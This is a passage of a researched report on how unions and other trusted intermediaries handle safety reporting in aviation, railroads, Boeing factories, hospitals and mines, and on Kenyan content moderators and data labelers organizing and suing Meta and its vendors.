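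At American, the memorandum was due to expire in January 2008, but the FAA extended it several times while the airline and its pilots' union, the Allied Pilots Association, negotiated. In April, the industrial safety magazine ISHN reported that the union wanted more protection for pilots who report and that the airline had been unwilling to grant it. The program ended in October. According to NBC DFW, the union accused American of using the program to discipline captains for inadvertent mistakes. An airline official called the ending "sad and incomprehensible" in *American Airlines safety program ends amid bickering with pilots*. In USA Today's *Three airlines drop self-reporting safety program*, the union's safety chief blamed a lack of trust, while the airline's flight safety manager said American wanted to renew the program.

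A more specific obstacle, according to the auditors, was that the two sides could not agree on wording to limit American's power to discipline a pilot over an event it had learned about independently. An airline without that power may worry that a pilot can escape discipline for a known mistake simply by filing a report, while pilots may worry that an airline with it will use their reports to work out where to look for other evidence. Both worries are reasonable, and a confidentiality rule alone does not settle them.

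Wider conflicts between management and the union probably made agreement harder. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008), an independent safety organization, criticized both sides for letting the program end during contract negotiations. Its magazine, AeroSafety World (2008), described years of troubled labor relations at American. This doesn't prove that either side used the program as leverage, but a safety program that needs both sides' agreement can be disrupted by their other disputes.

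The US Airways pilots' union withdrew from the airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in December 2008. Its president cited an impasse over pilots' ability to report "without fear of discipline". According to Cranky Flier's *US Airways Pilots End ASAP Participation* (2008), a union spokesperson said no pilot had faced discipline over anything revealed in an ASAP report, and the airline said it was not seeking any changes to the program. The union apparently left because of what the airline might do in the future.

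Most of the programs resumed fairly soon. Delta's pilots returned in January 2009 at the FAA's urging. By May, US Airways had a new memorandum with its pilots and American was close to one, but the audit records no return at Comair. FlightGlobal reported that American and its union reached their agreement after a "concerted effort" that had begun only the week before. Earlier talks had long failed, so this speed suggests that unwillingness to settle had been at least as great an obstacle as the wording.

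Pilots who file reports have since gained more protection from FAA action. At the time of these disputes, the FAA closed a report without action only if it had no other source of information about the event. Otherwise it sent the pilot a warning notice or a letter of correction. It stopped sending these for accepted reports in October 2015. A 2018 law also requires committees to presume that a report qualifies unless they find a reason to exclude it. But the 2020 circular still lets an airline discipline a pilot on independent evidence, which was the point in dispute at American.

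### Five properties of a trusted intermediary

The aviation programs suggest that a trusted intermediary needs confidentiality, independence, competence, standing with whoever receives the reports, and something to offer the people who report. No controlled study has tested this list, but each item addresses a problem that arose in practice.

NASA's reports are confidential rather than anonymous. Its analysts keep the reporter's name until they no longer need it, so they can phone to ask what a vague sentence means. It also helps to disclose the hazard while withholding the reporter's name. NASA publishes reports without names, while the secrecy of ASAP reports kept even federal auditors from reading them. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, an FAA order of October 28, 2026 generally exempts information that companies and other groups voluntarily submit to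 a national safety partnership from freedom of information requests. The FAA may still publish findings without identifying details. The order may encourage companies to share more, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check what the FAA does with the information.

The intermediary must be independent of anyone who can punish the reporter. The FAA learned this in 1975, when people distrusted it even though it offered a waiver. A union meets this condition because it cannot fire a pilot or suspend a certificate. But it is not neutral, since it also bargains over its members' pay and defends them in disciplinary cases. That may be why members trust it, but it may also lead the airline to suspect the union of shielding them. The three-member committee deals with this by requiring the union's representative to persuade an airline manager and an inspector, although the inspector may have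 loyalties too, as the El Paso case showed.

Recipients pay attention to the reports because the intermediaries who review them are competent. NASA employs experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and ALPA has its members practice on mock review committees. They need this expertise partly to recognize serious hazards that look minor. Reynard wrote that reports that seemed trivial on their own sometimes pointed to an important problem when analysts combined them. An intermediary that forwarded every report unread would leave this work to the recipient, who might not do it.

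An organization has standing when the recipients of its warnings have a reason to answer. NASA has no authority over airports or airlines, but the FAA funds ASRS and takes part in regular calls about its alerts. In 2023, a representative of Los Angeles airport answered an alert about confusing taxiway markings by saying the airport would enlarge and move one of them. A pilots' union gets its standing from the memorandum, which puts its representative on a committee with the airline and an inspector from the regulator. The airline can still reject a recommendation, but the rejection is recorded and the inspector can see it.

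A union can negotiate protections for members who report safety problems, but only the FAA can waive a federal penalty, and only the airline can promise not to discipline its own employee. These protections lapse if the agreement does. Reporters also want to know that someone read their reports. Reynard thought few things were as frustrating as volunteering an account to a government body and hearing nothing back, so ASRS sends a letter of thanks, and an ASAP reporter learns the outcome of the case. The waivers work best for people who report their own mistakes. Someone who reports a fault in a company's product has usually broken no safety rule and needs protection from retaliation instead.

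## Union roles in safety reporting on railways, in aircraft factories, hospitals and mines

Airline pilots had advantages that few data workers share. An airline cannot replace a captain quickly, the regulator can encourage reporting by waiving penalties against a pilot's certificate, and the pilots' unions were strong enough to withdraw from programs they distrusted. If reporting through a union works only under such conditions, the airline programs are a poor guide to data work. Train crews, aircraft assemblers, nurses and coal miners have less of at least one of these advantages, and unions have worked on safety for all of them.

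### Close calls on the railroads

Under a 1908 federal law, injured railroad workers in the United States get compensation only if they prove the railroad was negligent, and the amount depends on each side's share of the blame. Each side therefore gains if the other is at fault, which discourages both from discussing what went wrong. Federal rules also give locomotive engineers a reason to stay silent, because the railroad must withdraw the certification they need to drive a train if they break certain operating rules.

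The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, set up the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) to get around these obstacles. Unions, railroads and the FRA took two years to negotiate a model agreement. Four railroads then tried the system for five years each: Union Pacific around North Platte from 2007, Canadian Pacific around Chicago from 2008, New Jersey Transit from 2009 and Amtrak from 2011.

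Suppose a crew damages a switch by driving a train through it when it is set the wrong way, which railroaders call a run-through switch. The crew sends a report to NASA, which took over handling these reports from a federal statistics bureau. NASA removes the names, as it does for pilots, combines reports of the same event and sends the result to a peer review team at the railroad. The team of union members, managers and an FRA inspector looks for causes. It might recommend reflective markers that make the switch's position easier to see, and senior managers decide whether to pay for them.

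To avoid discipline by the railroad for damage like this, the crew must also tell a manager without undue delay. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) then waives its rule on certification. In April 2026, the FRA's *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* made these waivers a permanent part of its regulations.

### Derailments at four railroads

The main evidence on C3RS is an FRA-sponsored study, *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019). The study followed each pilot program for five years, using interviews with workers and managers, attitude surveys, and comparisons of accident records from before and during the program. It refers to the railroads by number because they asked for confidentiality.

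| Site | Measure | Before | With C3RS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (freight) | Derailments from human error per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% |
| 2 (passenger) | Derailments from run-through switches per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% |
| 3 (passenger) | Yard derailments per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% (not statistically significant) |
| 4 (freight) | Derailments per year | 22 | 15 | −32% (−40% in areas without C3RS) |

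Site 1 has the best evidence, because the rate at a similar location on the same railroad barely changed over the same period, from 2.15 to 2.35. But Site 1 started at more than twice that rate, so it had more room to improve, and it was running another safety program at the time. The evaluators also chose what to measure at each site partly from what workers there had reported and what interviewees thought had changed. This is a sensible way to look for effects where they are likely, but it also makes it easier to mistake a chance result for an effect. At Site 2, for instance, they compared months in which someone reported a run-through switch with the years before the program and seven later months without such a report.

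The interviews with crews at Site 2 are more persuasive than the percentages. Before C3RS, crews that damaged a switch sometimes tried to fix it themselves to hide the damage from managers, and a bad repair could derail the next train. Once they had protection from discipline, crews called a manager, who had the switch repaired properly. The protection was enough to produce this benefit without the review team.

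It also made the railroad's records look worse. Recorded run-through switches rose at Site 2, and some people concluded that the program was doing harm. At Site 1, incidents in a category made up mostly of run-through switches rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month, while the cost of accidents from human error, adjusted for traffic, fell by 53 percent. The fall in cost could be chance (p = 0.10).

Workers at Site 4 filed more than three times as many reports per 100 eligible employees as those at any other site, but the program had no measurable effect on derailments. Many of the reports had too little detail for the review team to use. Ranney and colleagues concluded that some workers were filing mainly to escape discipline. But workers also had reasons to withhold detail, since management had introduced a harsher disciplinary system and one man lost six months of work over an offense related to his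 report. The share of surveyed workers willing to file fell from 82 to 62 percent at Site 4, while it rose from about half to 83 percent at Sites 1 and 2. Union members at Site 4 also did little to help carry out the team's recommendations, whereas those at other sites helped by training colleagues and explaining new procedures.

In *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA’s Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) later evaluated the larger program that grew out of the pilots. They found lower accident rates at participating railroads than at others in some cases, but not consistently, and could not separate the program's effect from that of everything else the railroads were doing. They also classified 232 changes that railroads had made in response to reports. About 44 percent were administrative or organizational, and only 16 percent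 were engineering changes. Review teams often lacked the authority or budget for larger changes.

Keeping reports confidential also takes time. NASA needed 30 to 90 days to process a report, partly because it held each one for at least 30 days to make it harder for managers to guess who had sent it. It could send a warning about an urgent hazard within five days. A month's delay may be acceptable for a report about a badly placed switch, because the switch will still be there, but an AI company may have replaced the model by then.

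### Why the large freight railroads stayed out

After the trials, both passenger railroads kept the program and both freight railroads left it. Site 1, which had the largest drop in derailments, feared that people would recognize it in NASA's national database. Site 4 wanted every member of a crew to file a report before any of them got protection, which would have produced fuller accounts. The local union agreed, but the national union did not support the change. Workers are more likely to trust a program that their union has consented to, but requiring that consent lets the union block improvements to the program.

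In March 2023, the seven largest freight railroads promised to join the federal close call reporting system, according to FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*. Negotiations then stalled because the railroads wanted to be able to discipline a worker who reported the same violation more than once in five years, Fortune (2024) reported. They cited aviation, where the FAA's waiver has a similar five-year condition.

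The railroads also had their own hotlines and review teams. In a letter published in Railway Age, their trade association argued that these gave the railroads information quickly enough to act before an accident. This is a reasonable point, given how long NASA takes. But the unions said that workers avoided the company hotlines for fear of retribution, which would make the hotlines' speed of little use.

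Norfolk Southern started a pilot of the confidential close call reporting system in January 2024, covering about 1,000 workers. The US Department of Transportation's *USDOT and FRA Continue Pressing on Rail Safety* (2024) estimated that more than 100,000 could benefit if the other large freight railroads joined. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads*, updated on August 24, 2026, lists 21 participants. Norfolk Southern, with its pilot, is the only large freight railroad among them, and the rest are passenger, heritage and smaller freight lines. BNSF is not listed, although an investigation by the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, described in *Freight Railroads Don’t Join Voluntary Safety Program, Report Finds*, found that it had begun a limited trial. The investigation also found that a federal working group set up to encourage participation had disbanded.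 In February 2026, the conductors' union, SMART-TD, was still calling for the large freight railroads to join, in Cassity's *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system* (2026).

Railroads may not learn much from a short trial. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examined a pilot at three terminals of one large freight railroad, planned for 12 months and later extended to about 18. Members of the review teams said that workers did not trust the pilot. The railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, and workers may have expected it to drop this one too. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected the terminology at its own terminal. When the researchers asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but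 it had not proposed a wider correction.

Like pilots, train crews have certificates, unions and a regulator that supports the program, but most freight crews still have no access to it. The railroads could decline to join, and the FRA relied on persuading them. An AI company could decline a similar invitation just as easily.

### Reporting agreements at Boeing

Aircraft assembly is closer to data work, because the workers build the product and a fault in it mainly endangers strangers. They also generally work under the manufacturer's FAA approval rather than a personal certificate, so the regulator has few penalties to waive when they report a problem. They need their employer to promise not to punish them for reporting.

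District 751 of the International Association of Machinists (IAM), which represents Boeing's assembly workers in Washington state, began pressing for protected reporting after Boeing moved to cut thousands of quality inspections in 2018. Boeing, the union and the FAA set up an Event Review Committee modeled on the airlines' ASAP committees. IAM District 751 (2026) dates the committee to 2022, while IAM District 751's *New Committee Appointees Strengthen Union Voice on Safety and Quality* (2025) gives 2023. The FAA stepped back in 2024, but Boeing and the union kept the committee and wrote it into a memorandum of understanding during contract negotiations.

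A mechanic who realizes that he has skipped a step in an installation can report it through Speak Up, Boeing's reporting channel. The memorandum requires at least two union representatives, who read every report that a member files and make sure that those meeting the criteria are reviewed. If the committee accepts the report, Boeing cannot use it to discipline the mechanic, except in limited cases of serious misconduct. Members have also reported incorrect training and processes that could cause problems later. Because the representatives read every member's report, they can notice when several people report the same problem or when a report goes unanswered.

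This is good evidence that a company will promise protection to production workers who hold no license, at least when a strong union bargains for it. It is less clear how well the promise works, because the union's article quotes its representatives and a steward saying that it does but gives no count of reports accepted or faults corrected. The FAA's departure is also a loss, because the committee only makes recommendations and Boeing can now reject one without a regulator present.

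SPEEA, the union for Boeing's engineers, proposed a similar agreement, an ASAP with Boeing and the FAA, on January 31, 2024, weeks after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. SPEEA said the plan would let members report any production or design error, including their own. In a memo that April, SPEEA (2024) complained that Boeing's counterproposal would "severely restrict" the program and that the company had not engaged seriously with the union's attempts to discuss safety. The memo gives only the union's account of an unfinished negotiation.

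Boeing may have had more to fear from the engineers' reports, because a design error can affect every aircraft of a given type, while a missed step in an installation usually affects only one. Similarly, a data worker who admits to approving a wrong answer has identified one bad rating, but one who reports that following the guidelines means approving dangerous answers is questioning the client's own decision.

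The Boeing agreement also has a limit that would matter to anyone employed by a vendor, because its protected reporting may not extend to suppliers. District 751 represents workers at Hytek Finishes, which treats aircraft parts for Boeing. The same 2026 issue of the union's paper announces a new contract there with gains in wages, shift premiums and promotion reviews, but mentions no reporting committee. Even a union with members at both companies may find it hard to win the same protection at a supplier.

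### The nurses' objection form

Nurses have a way to report unsafe conditions that does not require the employer's agreement. A nurse who finds too few staff for the patients on the unit first objects aloud to the supervisor. The nurse can then fill in an "assignment despite objection" form, describing the problem and how it affects patients or is likely to. National Nurses United's *Assignment Despite Objection* has boxes for problems such as missing equipment, workplace violence and sending nurses to units where they cannot work safely. It also has a box for technology that does not work as intended or interferes with a nurse's professional judgment.

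The nurse still does the work. An older National Nurses United form states that the nurse is not refusing the assignment and that "full responsibility for the consequences" rests with the employer. NFFE Local 1's *Purpose of Assignment Despite Objection Form*, a guide from a union of federal employees, tells members that this protects their licenses. A written objection is useful evidence that a nurse gave warning, but a licensing board or court would decide for itself who was responsible.

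When nurses at the University of Chicago's hospital report unsafe conditions on a form, their supervisor gets the top copy, an elected committee of nurses gets the second and the union's labor representative gets the third, according to National Nurses United. The committee uses the forms to track these conditions. NFFE Local 1 looks for trends in the forms and takes its findings to management or, if necessary, to Congress and federal watchdogs. Unlike a report to NASA, the form is not anonymous, because the supervisor can read the nurse's name. Other nurses can add their names, which makes it harder to single one out.

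Researchers have hardly studied the forms, so it is hard to establish whether anyone acts on them. Unions do report successes. A nurse at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, told National Nurses United that nurses on the trauma care unit filed forms every day for two weeks, after which managers stopped canceling nurses' shifts and staffed the unit properly. This may well be true, but nurses at the hospital had also petitioned and protested for months over another safety issue, so the forms were not the only pressure on managers. Unions also have little reason to print stories in their magazines about forms that managers ignored.

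The forms probably have more influence in bulk, because a hospital can dismiss one nurse's complaint more easily than thousands of dated records. The New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) cites press coverage of its 2019 contract campaign, in which it presented 3,800 protests of assignment signed by more than 20,000 nurses. A data workers' association could collect records in the same way without recognition from a vendor, though its members would have to describe faults without breaching their NDAs. A vendor can also replace a rater more easily than a hospital can replace a nurse.

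### Fewer deaths and more reported injuries in union mines

The railroad studies cover reporting programs, while coal mining research provides evidence on the broader question of whether unionized workplaces are safer. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, used federal records to compare union and nonunion underground mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, adjusting for differences such as size, state, productivity and mining method. Unionization was associated with 14 to 32 percent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 percent fewer deaths. The association was especially strong in larger mines.

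Yet an earlier version of Morantz's study found that union mines reported more total injuries and more non-traumatic injuries. Her explanation, as summarized by Stanford Law School, is that nonunion mines probably reported a smaller share of their injuries. Deaths and amputations are hard to conceal, but a miner with a sore back can keep working without reporting it. Morantz therefore relied on deaths and traumatic injuries, which are the least prone to underreporting.

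A safer mine can have a worse injury record if its miners report a larger share of injuries. Suppose a nonunion mine has 10 serious injuries and 60 minor ones in a year, and its miners report all the serious injuries but only half the minor ones. Its record shows 40 injuries. A union mine of the same size has 8 serious injuries and 50 minor ones, and its miners report all the serious injuries and 45 of the minor ones, so its record shows 53. The union mine appears about a third more dangerous, although it had fewer injuries of both kinds.

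Morantz's results do not prove that the union prevented the deaths, because miners did not join unions at random and union mines may have differed in ways that the records do not capture. The results also do not identify what the union did that might have helped. Earlier research had found no benefit in the 1970s and 1980s, and the association grew stronger after the 1990s began. Safety+Health's *Union mines have fewer serious injuries* lists possible reasons, including more professional union safety programs, better labor relations and changes in federal scrutiny. The agency that supplied the data on which mines were unionized does not let Morantz share it, so other researchers cannot rerun the analysis from her files.

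Her explanation for the extra minor injuries is still plausible, and it fits what happened on the railroads, where crews protected from discipline reported more damaged switches. It also suggests that AI companies could easily misread safety complaints. A company that ranked its vendors by the number of complaints might drop the one whose workers felt safe enough to make them.

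## Who may speak for the workers: moderators and data labelers in Kenya

Kenyan content moderators voted to form an African Content Moderators Union in 2023, and data labelers launched the Data Labelers Association in 2025. Each group then had to persuade companies and officials that it represented the workers. Airline and railroad unions did not have this problem when they joined safety reporting programs, because employers had long accepted that they spoke for the crews. Kenyan law gives a registered and recognized union powers that other groups lack, but the workers have made some progress without those powers, mostly through the courts and the press.

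### An organizer loses his job

In 2019, Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, started a group called the Alliance with more than 100 colleagues. They tried to negotiate over pay and mental health care, according to Africa Solutions Media Hub (2023), and threatened to strike. Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* reports that Sama fired Motaung, accusing him of putting its relationship with Facebook at risk. Sama told the others they were expendable, and they gave up.

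If that report is right, Sama treated a pay dispute as a threat to its contract. A vendor would presumably dislike it even more if a moderator criticized the client itself by complaining that Facebook's rules left dangerous posts online.

Kenyan law favored Motaung on paper. Kenya Law's *Labour Relations Act* (2007), the country's union statute, forbids employers to dismiss anyone for helping to form a union. It also covers "anticipated" membership, so the protection starts before the union exists. A worker who alleges a breach must prove what the employer did, and the employer must then prove that this did not infringe the worker's rights. These rules are fairly generous, but a fired worker can enforce them only by bringing a case.

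### Getting Meta into a Kenyan court

Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union busting. He asked for compensation, for the right to unionize, and for outsourced moderators to get the same pay and healthcare as Meta's own employees. A Kenyan law firm, Nzili and Sumbi, took the case with support from Foxglove, a British nonprofit that campaigns against abuses by large technology companies. A month later, lawyers for Facebook and Sama asked the court to stop Motaung from talking to the press, according to Nothias, a New York University researcher who reviewed the Kenyan cases in 2026. About 80 nonprofits publicly supported him.

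Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri declined to remove the company from the case. JURIST's *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue* (2023) reports that he thought it premature to strike out the claim. According to Nothias, Gakeri was persuaded partly by the argument that Meta offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue from them. The ruling let Motaung continue his case against Meta but did not decide whether the company had wronged him.

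In January 2023, Sama's moderation work for Facebook was coming to an end, with the loss of more than 200 jobs. More than 180 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the vendor that took over the work. They alleged that Sama had dismissed them unfairly, partly for trying to organize a union, and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices.

DW's *Kenya* reports that in June 2023 the employment court made an interim finding that Meta was the moderators' "principal" employer, because they used Meta's software and worked to its performance and accuracy standards. The reasoning resembles the American idea of a joint employer. If a final judgment adopted it, a moderators' union could argue that Meta also had to negotiate. That argument would still face a difficulty, because the union statute defines an employer as someone who has entered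 into a contract of service to employ a person, and the moderators had signed their contracts with Sama.

The moderators gained little from their interim success in court. The court had ordered Meta to provide them with proper medical and psychological care, but in December 2023 it refused to hold Meta in contempt. Settlement talks had collapsed that October. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling, whereas Sama had said during the talks that it was pleased to take part. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stop the two cases. One claimant called this "a significant victory" in ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

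The moderators have also submitted medical evidence to the courts. The head of mental health services at Nairobi's main public hospital diagnosed more than 140 of them with conditions including post-traumatic stress disorder, and concluded that moderating Facebook was the primary cause. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) describes the reports. The diagnosed moderators were suing over their health, so the reports cannot show how common such illness is among moderators in general.

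The cases were still unresolved in late 2026. In February, the judge postponed rulings in both (Capital FM, *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners*, 2026). On April 22, the court ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify in the two cases, now joined into one (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). In mid-November, The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights group, was still calling for compensation for the workers (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026). Thirty former moderators have also brought a separate claim for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

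Seven years after his dismissal, Motaung still had no final judgment. A warning about a dangerous product could hardly wait that long. But in April the court ordered people connected with the client to come and answer questions. A recognized union at Sama could have made the vendor negotiate, but it could not have compelled them to do this.

### The vote of May 1, 2023

During the lawsuits, moderators for Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and ChatGPT met at a Nairobi hotel on Labor Day in 2023 and voted to form a union. Nation reported 200 people there, covering 14 African languages. Foxglove's *Looking back at the Nairobi content moderation summit* and most other accounts report over 150.

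Reports also differ on what the moderators did. Nation wrote that they had "established" a union. In *Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT content moderators in Kenya finally unionise*, Musau (2023) wrote that they had resolved to register one, and Motaung also spoke that day of a decision to register. The second version is more precise, because under Kenyan law a vote is one step toward a union and gives it no powers.

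The new union grew quickly. Context's *Mental trauma*, published that October, reported that it had around 400 members, most of them Kenyans, with some from Nigeria, Ghana, Uganda, Ethiopia and South Africa. Richard Mathenge, one of the organizers, said that some had joined in secret for fear of losing their jobs. Sama said that it supported its employees' right to unionize, had applauded the union's formation and would happily engage with such a group. At the time, former Sama moderators were suing the company for, among other things, firing people who had tried to organize.

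Secret membership makes it harder for a union to speak for workers. A union can tell an employer that it has 400 members, but the employer may want to know how many of them work there, and frightened workers don't want it to find out.

### What registration requires

Two people who want to found a union in Kenya must get a certificate from the Registrar of Trade Unions before they recruit anyone for it. They then have six months to apply for registration, which requires a constitution, an office in Kenya and a decision to register made at a meeting of at least 50 members. The Nairobi meeting was large enough by either count of attendance.

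The Registrar must also check that no registered union already represents a substantial part of the same workers, and must invite any such union to object. This can be a serious obstacle. In Kenya Law's *Kenya Salt Workers Union & 6 others v Registrar of Trade Unions* (2025), the would-be union had applied in January 2017 and was still in the Court of Appeal in February 2025, where the existing chemical workers' union took part in the case. In another case published by Kenya Law (2013), a group of founders argued that the rule came from the old constitution and conflicts with the present one, which they said guarantees labor rights without such a limit. The moderators may have had an easier path because, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes, they had the support of the Communications Workers' Union of Kenya, an established union that might otherwise have objected.

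Until a union has registered or has an application pending, the statute forbids anyone to perform "any act in furtherance of" it, apart from the steps needed to register. It also forbids anyone to act as one of the union's officials. Taken literally, this means an organizer who wrote to Sama on behalf of such a union could be breaking the law, although the same statute protects that organizer from dismissal for helping to form it. An unregistered union also cannot sue in its own name. Five public prosecutors who wanted a union had to take the Registrar to court as individuals in *Mugambi & 4 others v Registrar of Trade Unions* (2022), reported by Kenya Law.

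The moderators' union probably never completed this process. In October 2023, Motaung was still complaining about how long registration took. That month, *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) described a "drive to create" a union. Later accounts, including a documentary in *Data Workers Organizing* by Mathenge, one of the union's founders, describe the union as existing, but they record neither a certificate of registration nor a recognition agreement with any vendor. The press could have missed a registration, but the organizers had announced a vote with confetti and would probably have announced a certificate too.

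Recognition would have been even harder to win. A Kenyan union needs a simple majority of the eligible employees at a given employer, and the moderators' 400 members were spread over several companies. Many had already lost their jobs at Sama, so they could not count toward a majority there. The statute lets former workers in a sector serve as union officials, but only people employed in the sector may vote as members. Each time companies dismiss hundreds of moderators, a union therefore loses votes it needs, even if the dismissed workers are still willing to lead it.

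A 2026 court decision may help somewhat. It gave outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from workplace collective agreements, according to Omelo and Nyarianya's *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. COTU is Kenya's national federation of unions. The ruling's value to data workers depends on whether they have such an agreement, and Meta has none with a Kenyan moderators' union.

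The moderators' union has still done useful work. With the Swiss nonprofit PersonalData.IO, it used members' requests for their personal data to trace which firms stood between moderators and platforms, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. The union doesn't need to be registered to do this, because each person asks for their own data and the union only organizes the requests. Moderators can also sue without a registered union. In California, more than 10,000 moderators who blamed Facebook for psychological injuries obtained an $85 million settlement in 2021, according to Context, and Facebook also agreed to measures to make their work safer.

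### An association instead of a union

Many data labelers could not form a union in Kenya even if the Registrar were willing to register it. The statute defines a union as an association of employees, meaning people who work for wages or a salary, and labelers on online platforms are usually independent contractors. The Data Labelers Association accepts these contractors, along with moderators and people who transcribe recordings.

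In *Organizing Across Borders*, the association's president, the former labeler Kinyua, traces it to a workshop in Nairobi in August 2024. Content moderators from Essen in Germany described how they had won screen breaks and special glasses to reduce eye strain. The Kenyans were impressed and decided to start by giving their own group a legally recognized form, which Kinyua does not name. They launched the association on February 13, 2025, with money from research and advocacy groups, including the DAIR Institute and AI Now. Siasa Place, a Kenyan civic organization, mentored the founders and got them into policy discussions.

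According to Computer Weekly, 339 people joined the association in its first week. Membership had reached about 800 by October 2025 and 1,100 by June 2026. It grew without any employer's consent, which suggests that many workers wanted it.

The association has said it wants collective agreements with the data companies that act as intermediaries between labelers and large technology firms. Under the statute, only a union can make a collective agreement with an employer. A company could choose to sign an ordinary contract with the association, or to adopt the association's proposed code of conduct on pay, breaks and psychological support. The agreements the association has signed are with two civic groups, Siasa Place and Pollicy.

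An association that is not a registered union can presumably set wider aims than a union can, including product safety. The statute requires a registered union to have no purpose except trade union activities, and it limits the union's spending to listed purposes such as administration, labor disputes, members' welfare and lawsuits over employment rights. Paying a doctor to check whether a chatbot's medical answers are dangerous would not fit easily within that list, although the minister responsible can approve further purposes.

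So far it has mostly used this freedom for training and advocacy. Its vice president, Ephantus Kanyugi, said in 2026 that it had met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months. That would be 27 times its membership, so the training was presumably brief for most of them, or reached many who saw no reason to join. Kanyugi did not say what the training covered. The association has also spoken to politicians and the technology ministry. Its president wrote that visibility does not automatically lead to structural change, and that the founders had underestimated how much funding and staff they would need after the launch.

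Publicity may nevertheless be the association's best means of reaching a client. Kinyua said in an interview for the AI Now Institute (*Human Capital*, 2026) that "naming and shaming" had worked because companies dislike bad publicity for their products, but she gave no example of a change it had produced. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) mentions that the vendor CloudFactory now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. This is a possible result of the association's campaigning, but the article does not establish that the campaigning caused it. Publicity also puts workers at risk. One member told Computer Weekly that companies automatically dismissed low-level workers who spoke up, and that she had lost her own job for speaking on behalf of others.

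Kinyua is also worried about a business law passed in 2024, which she said lets workers sue only the outsourcing firm and not large technology companies. The association had campaigned against a bill of this kind. If she has described the law correctly, future claimants will find it much harder to sue the technology companies themselves, as Motaung did. The law has not ended the existing cases, since the court summoned the Meta-linked officials in April 2026.

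### Fifty-seven answers

In 2026, the association and WageIndicator, a nonprofit that collects data on wages, surveyed data workers in Kenya about their pay and conditions. The survey was voluntary and anonymous. The 57 workers who completed it were split about evenly between men and women, and their average age was 27.

After WageIndicator adjusted for hours, 94 percent of the women and 72 percent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Yet only two in ten men and none of the women earned WageIndicator's "living tariff", which adds the costs that self-employed people bear themselves, such as electricity, internet access and insurance. So a labeler can earn more than the legal minimum and still not earn enough to live on. In the month before the survey, women earned an average of about 21,850 shillings (roughly $170) from their main platform or vendor, and men about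 26,100 (roughly $200). These averages are not adjusted for hours, so part of the gap may come from men working longer.

Six in ten respondents found the work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten worried about their future. WageIndicator warns that the second figure may partly reflect the time of the survey, when Meta had ended its contract with Sama and more than 1,000 people were losing their jobs.

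The survey had 57 responses, and its sample was not random. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. "Two in ten men" probably means five or six people. The survey is enough to show a gap between the minimum wage and actual costs, and a union negotiator could use it to propose a better way of calculating pay, but it would not support a claim about Kenyan data workers as a whole.

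The published results include nothing about faults in the products. The same questionnaire could have included questions about whether workers had enough time to do a task accurately, or whether they had ever reported a dangerous output and received an answer. Adding these questions would have taken almost no extra work, and an association with 1,100 members across many companies is one of the few organizations that could ask them.

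### What the two bodies have asked for

Most of the demands made by each body, or by its leaders on its behalf, concern working conditions.

| Demand | Made by | Kind of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Better pay | Both | Working conditions |
| Mental health support | Both | Working conditions |
| Fair recruitment and chances of promotion | Moderators' union | Working conditions |
| More training | Moderators' union | Working conditions, though it could also improve moderation |
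| Health cover and no arbitrary closing of accounts | Data Labelers Association | Working conditions |
| An end to harsh non-disclosure agreements | Data Labelers Association | Both |
| To know who the client is and what the technology is for | President of the Data Labelers Association | Both |

Moderators have complained about non-disclosure agreements too, and Motaung said at the Nairobi meeting that some felt silenced by them. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that the association's stated aims include ending the harshest ones. Looser agreements would let workers describe their trauma to a therapist and a model's faults to somebody who could act on them.

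Kinyua's wish to know the client comes closest to a product-safety demand. She said she wanted to talk with the people she works for and to know whether the technology was "something that's supposed to help people", and that she might have useful feedback. Unless a labeler knows that the boxes she draws are for a self-driving car, she can only follow the instructions and cannot tell which mistakes are dangerous.

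Neither body has prominently demanded a way to report dangerous posts or model answers and get a reply. Meta told Context that it encourages content reviewers to raise issues and regularly commissions independent audits of its vendors. Odongo, working from court records, found that Sama's moderators reportedly had no transparent process for reporting even labor law violations or workplace hazards. Workers without such a process have little reason to expect a reply if they report a danger to Facebook's users.

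### Who took the dangerous posts to court

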